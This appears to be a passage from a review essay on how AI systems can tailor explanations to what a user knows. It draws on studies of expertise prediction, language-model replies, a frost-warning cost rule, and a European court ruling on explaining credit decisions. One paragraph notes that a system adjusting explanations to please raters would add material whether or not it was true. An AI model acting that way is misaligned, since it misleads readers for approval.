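One student asked the chatbot to explain everything about two methods that computers use to schedule tasks. From the text alone, the model classed the student as a novice because the request was so broad. But the student had typed the technical terms quickly, with few corrections. When the model also had this typing data, it predicted "expert", which matched the student's own rating.

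The model also sees ten other queries by the same person, each with the person's own rating. Its instructions are to estimate the person's usual level from these and then adjust it for the current query:

predicted level = usual level + adjustment

The adjustment is normally −1, 0 or +1. The table shows the average difference between the predictions and the students' own ratings.

| Information given to the model, besides the ten rated examples | Average error, in levels |
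|---|---|
| Typing only | 0.790 |
| Text only | 0.488 |
| Text and typing | 0.398 |

Park and colleagues compare the last figure with 1.162 for the best of four earlier methods, a reduction of about 66%. That method is a weak baseline, since always predicting "novice" would also have beaten it. *ExPerT* is still much more accurate than a constant guess, but it uses ten answers from the same person, and its accuracy fell when the examples came from other people. The system therefore still asks users first, then uses the text and typing to avoid asking again for every query.

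In the main study, the students rated their satisfaction with answers written for their level at 4.36 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.71 for ordinary answers. The answers written for their level used the level the students had reported, so this comparison did not test the predictions. Sixteen of the students later returned to rate new answers to 522 of their old queries. Their average ratings were 3.59 for answers written without a level, 4.01 for those using the reported level and 3.98 for those using the predicted level. The last two did not differ reliably, which suggests that the predictions were good enough for this purpose.

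Neither study included answers written for the wrong level. The chatbot received both the reader's level and guidance on how to write for such a reader, and the guidance might have improved its answers even if the level had been wrong. The experiments by Wittwer and colleagues ruled out a similar explanation by showing some experts another person's results. The students' ratings also don't show whether they understood the answers they preferred any better.

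Outside the laboratory, typing is an unreliable signal of what a person knows, because people also type slowly when they are tired, use an unfamiliar keyboard or have a motor impairment. Park and colleagues add that recording how people type raises privacy concerns, since typing patterns may identify someone.

### Do language models adapt to the reader?

An accurate user model helps only if the system can write for the person it describes. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) examined 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. They had GPT-4 judge the user's expertise from the user's messages and, separately, how much expertise Copilot's replies assumed. In 57.4% of conversations, the replies assumed more expertise than the user had shown, and in only 4.2% they assumed less.

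Users seemed less satisfied when replies assumed too little knowledge, especially in complex tasks. But the correlation was weak, and the satisfaction ratings also came from a model. The estimates of expertise may be poor too. When Park and colleagues used the same instructions to classify their students' expertise over a whole task, the predictions were off by 1.3 levels on average and clustered around "intermediate".

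Other researchers told models what the reader knew. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain film recommendations, sometimes for a reader who knew nothing about how recommender systems work and sometimes for one who understood the basics. As intended, explanations for lay readers avoided jargon, while those for informed readers often mentioned algorithms or knowledge graphs.

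That doesn't show that either group was better served. The 216 people who rated the explanations saw none of the versions for informed readers. They gave the highest ratings to a version for lay readers in which the model had no information about the viewer's tastes and made them up. Longer and harder texts also tended to get higher ratings. A system that adjusted its explanations to please these raters would have learned to add material regardless of whether it was true or readers needed it.

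Models seem better at simplifying than at writing for people who know a lot. In *ELI-Why* (2025), GPT-4's explanations often missed their intended educational level and were especially uninformative for advanced learners. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.1, for simpler and more complex versions of answers to scientific questions. Among the simpler versions, complexity changed in the right direction from one version to another, but among the more complex ones, most models got the direction right at a rate close to chance. Newer models may do better. In the study by Park and colleagues, students who considered themselves proficient or expert were also the least likely to find the chatbot's information appropriate for their level, although half of the answers they saw took that level into account.

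### Deciding whether to include a step

No method can establish for certain what a user knows, so the system has to weigh two possible mistakes. As an illustration, suppose that leaving out a step the user lacks costs *g*, and stating a step the user already has costs *r*. If *p* is the chance that the user lacks the step, the expected costs are:

leaving it out: p × g

stating it: (1 − p) × r

Stating the step is cheaper when

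p > r / (r + g)

If a missing step is four times as bad as a redundant one (*g* = 4 and *r* = 1), the system should include any step that the user has more than a 20% chance of not knowing. The table applies this threshold to the frost warning, with invented probabilities.

| Step and reader | Chance that the reader lacks it | Expected cost of leaving it out | Expected cost of stating it | Decision |
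|---|---|---|---|---|
| When blossom starts to die, for the nephew | 90% | 3.60 | 0.10 | State |
| When blossom starts to die, for the owner | 2% | 0.08 | 0.98 | Leave out |
| Tonight's forecast low, for the owner | 50% | 2.00 | 0.50 | State |
| Minus 3 is colder than minus 2, for either | 1% | 0.04 | 0.99 | Leave out |

With this rule, a rough user model may be enough. The program would state the threshold whether the chance that the nephew knew it was 90% or 30%, so its estimate can be quite wrong without changing the decision. But the rule needs a probability for each step, and a system like *ExPerT* predicts only a general level. Someone would still have to work out how likely a person at that level is to know when blossom dies.

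Small risks can also add up. If an explanation has ten steps and each has a 10% chance of being new to the user, the rule leaves out all ten. If the chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one step is new to the user.

The harms are harder to estimate than the probabilities. In the ratings that Blom and colleagues collected, missing evidence did clear harm and truisms did little or none, which suggests that *g* is larger than *r*. Wittwer's two kinds of mistake did similar harm, but they were mistakes about a person's general level, not about single steps. The ratio also depends on the stakes. If the owner could lose her crop by misunderstanding a warning, *g* might be 99 times *r*, and the system should include anything she has more than a 1% chance of lacking.

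### Letting the user open the details

A wrong guess about what the user knows does less harm if the system hides a step instead of deleting it. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) recommends showing a short explanation first and giving more when the user asks, as people do in conversation. The user then decides what is missing, so the system needs less information about them.

Optional details only help if people open them. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), 24 users of a tutoring system opened explanations for about three quarters of their hints, on average, but they were less likely to reach pages that took more clicks. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), only 7 of 16 people opened the explanations at all when they had to do so themselves. Another group, who saw the first page automatically, paid it about as much attention as people who had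 chosen to open it.

The design of an explanation also affects how often people open further details. *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021) found that 48% of people who could explore an explanation further did so. In that study, 55.6% of users chose to see what reviewers had reported when the explanation was a table, but only 3.7% did when it was text. People may open more when their task depends on it. In *XNLI* (2023), users of a data analysis tool looked at how it had interpreted their request in 79 of 95 cases where the result was unexpected, and in 125 of 149 cases where it was expected.

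The illustrative rule can take these figures into account. Suppose that half of the users who lack a hidden step open it, with a loss of 0.5 for the trouble, while the rest suffer the full loss of 4. The average loss for these users is then 2.25, and the system should put the step in the main text if the chance that the user lacks it is above 31%, instead of 20%. But the studies counted everyone who opened an explanation, not just those who needed it, and someone who wrongly believes they know when blossom dies has no reason to open one.

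Which explanations people open may be a poor guide to what they already know. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) studied a tool for checking whether algorithms are fair and found that how often people clicked or hovered over explanations was unrelated to how well they understood the tool, partly because curious and confused people behaved in the same way. Some participants barely used these explanations at first and went back to the general information page when they were unsure. Others wanted the tutorial to remain available, so a system shouldn't remove a step for good because the user once ignored it.

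## When should a step stay in although the user knows it?

A familiar step can be worth reading when the owner doesn't have the fact in mind or doesn't know whether the program has it right. The cost rule for the frost warning leaves out these cases and treats every step she already knows as a waste of her time.

### Surprising conclusions

Suppose the forecast low is minus 3 again, but this time the program predicts no frost damage. The owner asks why, because she knows open blossom starts to die at about minus 2. The program could answer, "The buds are still closed, and closed buds can survive minus 3." Or it could start with the fact that prompted her question: "Minus 3 would damage open blossom, but the buds are still closed." She already knows the first half of the second answer, and the conclusion doesn't depend on it, so the smallest-set rule would remove it.

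Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users’ Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, tested explanations that start this way. Their software explains decision trees, programs that reach a prediction through a series of questions about a case. One tree predicts whether a childcare centre will give a child a priority place, put the child on the waiting list or reject the application. The basic explanation lists the facts that led to the prediction, and the longer version first mentions a fact that pointed to a different outcome.

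To find such a fact, the software compares probabilities. In one type of conflict, it looks for a fact *x* that makes the predicted outcome C no more likely than usual, and makes another outcome C′ the most likely one:

P(C | x) ≤ P(C)

P(C′ | x) > P(C′)

P(C′ | x) > P(C | x)

In one case, the tree predicted a priority place for a child who already had good childcare. Only 11% of children with good childcare got a priority place and 54% went on the waiting list, compared with 32% and 34% of all applicants. The longer explanation therefore began by saying that one might expect this child to go on the waiting list. It then said that among children in average health whose parents had demanding jobs, those with good childcare were almost certain to get a priority place.

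In the first study, 41 people judged childcare cases and another 42 judged whether customers would leave a telecoms company. For each case, they saw the relevant percentages, guessed the outcome, and then saw the tree's prediction with both explanations side by side. So the longer explanation opened with figures they had just seen. The table shows how much higher or lower they rated the longer explanation than the basic one, on a scale from 1 to 5. Asterisks mark statistically reliable differences, and "unexpected" includes cases where people couldn't decide on a guess.

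| What people rated | Childcare, expected prediction | Childcare, unexpected | Telecoms, expected prediction | Telecoms, unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +0.37* | +0.58* | +0.19 | +0.63* |
| Help in understanding the AI's reasoning | +0.41* | +0.95* | +0.10 | +0.37 |
| Willingness to act on the prediction | +0.23* | +0.53* | −0.03 | +0.42* |
| Irrelevant, misleading or contradictory content | +0.26* | 0.00 | +0.25 | 0.00 |

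People valued the longer explanation most when the prediction surprised them. When it didn't, the childcare group noticed more irrelevant or misleading content in the longer version, though they still rated it higher on everything else.

Some of the longer explanations added only familiar figures. People preferred these to the basic version by 66 choices to 25 for childcare and 69 to 27 for telecoms. Others also included the new information that a fact people might expect to matter had made no difference. People preferred these by 46 to 20 for childcare but split almost evenly for telecoms, 48 to 51. The preference for longer explanations therefore didn't depend on their containing something new. Length may have helped, since the longer explanations averaged 60 words and the basic ones 29, but it can't be the whole reason, because people didn't prefer the longer version in the last comparison.

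These ratings and preferences don't test understanding, and participants had known the figures for only a minute. They are still good evidence that people can welcome a familiar fact when it explains why the conclusion seemed wrong.

A designer who wants short explanations could reply that this only justifies including such facts when the prediction is surprising. Maruf and colleagues argue that systems often can't tell what a user expects, and that the longer explanations at worst make no difference. In their childcare ratings, though, the longer explanations seem to do slightly worse when the prediction is expected. Their software can estimate from the data which predictions are likely to surprise people, but they don't claim it finds what users actually expect. The orchard owner's expectations come from decades of growing apples, so a program would do better to ask her what she expects.

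A surprising conclusion might also lead someone to give up a correct belief. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, gave participants general rules, a fact, and new information that contradicted what followed from them. For example, participants might read that worried people find it hard to concentrate and that a certain person is worried, then learn that this person concentrates well. Rejecting either the rule or the fact would remove the contradiction.

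In the first experiment, 62 people explained such contradictions. Of the explanations the researchers could classify, 83% implied changing or rejecting a rule. One such explanation was that some worried people have good ways of coping. In the second experiment, 60 people received explanations like these and said how they would revise their beliefs. About 86% of the revisions changed a rule or more than two statements.

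The third experiment, with another 60 people, used statements about specific cases instead of general rules. In two of the three problem types, a single change would have restored consistency, but people made an average of 2.14 changes in one type and 2.87 in the other.

Model reconciliation assumes that users who receive a correction change only the belief it corrects. These results suggest they may change other beliefs too. If the orchard owner's nephew has just learned that blossom dies at minus 2, and the program then predicts no damage at minus 3, he may decide that blossom is hardier than he thought. Repeating the threshold would tell him it still holds.

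However, the experiments didn't test whether repeating a rule makes people less likely to change it. The rules were everyday generalisations with obvious exceptions, and the explanations in the second experiment described such exceptions and supposedly came from a trustworthy source, so it is unsurprising that people changed the rules. They would probably be slower to doubt that minus 3 is colder than minus 2.

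### Mistakes in the system's assumptions

The program should include the sentence "The trees are in full bloom" in its warning, even though the owner can see her trees, because it is the premise she is best able to check. Suppose the program works out the date of bloom from previous years, and this spring is late. The buds are still closed, so the warning is wrong. If she reads the sentence, she will spot the mistake.

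One can add this benefit to the earlier cost rule. Let *q* be the chance that the system's premise is false, *d* the chance that the user would notice if she read it, and *m* the cost of missing the mistake. As before, *p* is the chance that she lacks the step, and *g* and *r* are the costs of wrongly omitting and wrongly stating it. Roughly, the system should state the step when

p × g + q × d × m > (1 − p) × r

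In this example, *g* is still 4, *r* is still 1, and *p* is 1% for both steps in the table. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Chance that it is false (q) | Chance that the owner notices (d) | Cost of missing the mistake (m) | Cost of leaving it out | Cost of stating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trees are in full bloom | 5% | 90% | 40 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| Minus 3 is colder than minus 2 | 0% | – | – | 0.04 | 0.99 |

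The program should therefore mention the bloom but still leave out the comparison. In general, the facts most worth including for the user to check are those that could be false and that she can verify, which excludes most truisms. A truism could help her spot a mistake in the data, but she could usually spot it from the data alone. If the program read a Fahrenheit forecast as Celsius, it might conclude that there was no danger because 26 degrees is warmer than minus 2. The owner would see the problem as soon as she read that the forecast low was 26 degrees.

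In the study by Blom and colleagues, the experts who used footnotes to confirm the obvious may have wanted this kind of check. There is also evidence that people fill gaps in an explanation without realising it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for a program that predicts the risk of a disease. For each kind, participants judged two statements. The explanation settled whether the first was true or false but left the second open, so the right answer to the second was that they couldn't tell.

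For example, one explanation was a chart of how important each measurement was to the program overall. Participants had to judge whether a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk, but the chart didn't show whether each measurement raised or lowered it.

Depending on the explanation, between 50% and 85% of participants correctly judged the statements it settled. But no more than 39% recognised that the explanation left the other statement open, and those who thought they could judge that statement were more confident than those who realised they couldn't. Participants were least likely to notice that the statement was open with the two explanations they understood best.

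Similarly, if the frost warning doesn't mention the bloom, the owner may assume that the program knows what she saw that morning. Xuan and colleagues don't show how often this would happen. They didn't compare a full explanation with a shortened one or ask people to find mistakes in the program's information.

Their results also give a reason not to print everything. One of the four explanations was the complete model, shown as a formula or a tree diagram. People correctly judged only half of the statements it settled, though they could also answer "cannot infer". A false premise may be as hard to find among 50 true ones as when the program leaves it out.

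Explanations can also hide which factors a system does not use. In a second study by Maruf and colleagues, 89 people played patients and saw a decision tree's predictions of their risk of heart disease. They could ask six follow-up questions. When their goal was to understand the prediction, the second most popular question was which factors the tree did not use. These were blood pressure, diabetes and triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The smallest explanation of a prediction leaves them out, since it contains only premises that the system used. But a doctor might trust the tree less after learning that it does not take diabetes into account.

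### Decisions that people have a right to challenge

A person who wants to challenge a decision may need to see familiar facts even if they understand how the system works. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of CK, a woman in Austria who wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment.

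The agency told CK that it had weighted certain data about her equally when calculating her score. It argued that it could withhold anything further because of trade secrets. An Austrian court held that this explanation didn't satisfy the EU's data protection law. When CK tried to enforce that decision, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert listed her data, the formula, her value for each factor, and other scores from the six months before and after hers, among other things. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

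The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. This right covers decisions that software makes without human involvement and that significantly affect the person. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a company can't meet this requirement merely by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. The company must explain the system even if it is complex.

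Under this ruling, printing a proof trace isn't enough, but a company also can't omit a fact just because the person already knows it. The explanation must let CK understand which of her personal data the agency used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. CK knows her address and date of birth, but she can't object to their role in her score unless she knows that the agency used them.

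The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. People seem to want this information. When the simulated patients' goal was to change their predicted risk, their most popular question was which changes would do so. They rated the answer 6.27 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 5.12 for the basic explanation.

An explanation can be short and clear, as required, and still be false. The Vienna court saw clear signs that this had happened to CK. The information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the actual assessment had led to her being refused a €10 contract. The Court of Justice held that if the two results differed, the agency would have to explain why. CK had reason to be suspicious because the explanation contradicted the refusal. She would have found it harder to detect a false explanation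 that fitted the refusal.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person affected may see.

### Separating the full record from the explanation

A designer can keep a full record for checking and write a short explanation for reading. In November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the proof within a day, and several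 independently written programs confirmed that it was valid.

The Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis has 17 million lines, which is too long to read to learn why the hypothesis is true. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) therefore provides a separate guide, written with the help of AI models, alongside Rubinstein's own computer checks. The 22 November draft has 265 pages. It lists the gaps in its argument as 13 numbered hypotheses and identifies what it takes from the Lean proof, so readers can see what is missing.

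Three days later, a 76,000-line version of the proof appeared, and it also passed Rubinstein's checks. It is less than half a percent of the original length, but shortening a record meant for a computer to check doesn't by itself turn it into an explanation.

The frost program could likewise keep its proof trace for an engineer and give the owner two or three sentences. Unlike an explanation that expands on request, this doesn't rely on her to open the details. But someone has to check the trace, and the short explanation has to match it.

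Separation also works better for reasoning than for facts about the world. A computer can check that each step in a proof follows from earlier ones, but the Lean and Mathlib communities still relied on human experts to confirm that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis. In the orchard, an engineer could check every line of the trace without noticing that the buds are closed. The owner would notice, but she is unlikely to read the trace on a night when she may have to protect her crop, so the sentence about the bloom belongs in the short explanation even though she saw the trees that morning.
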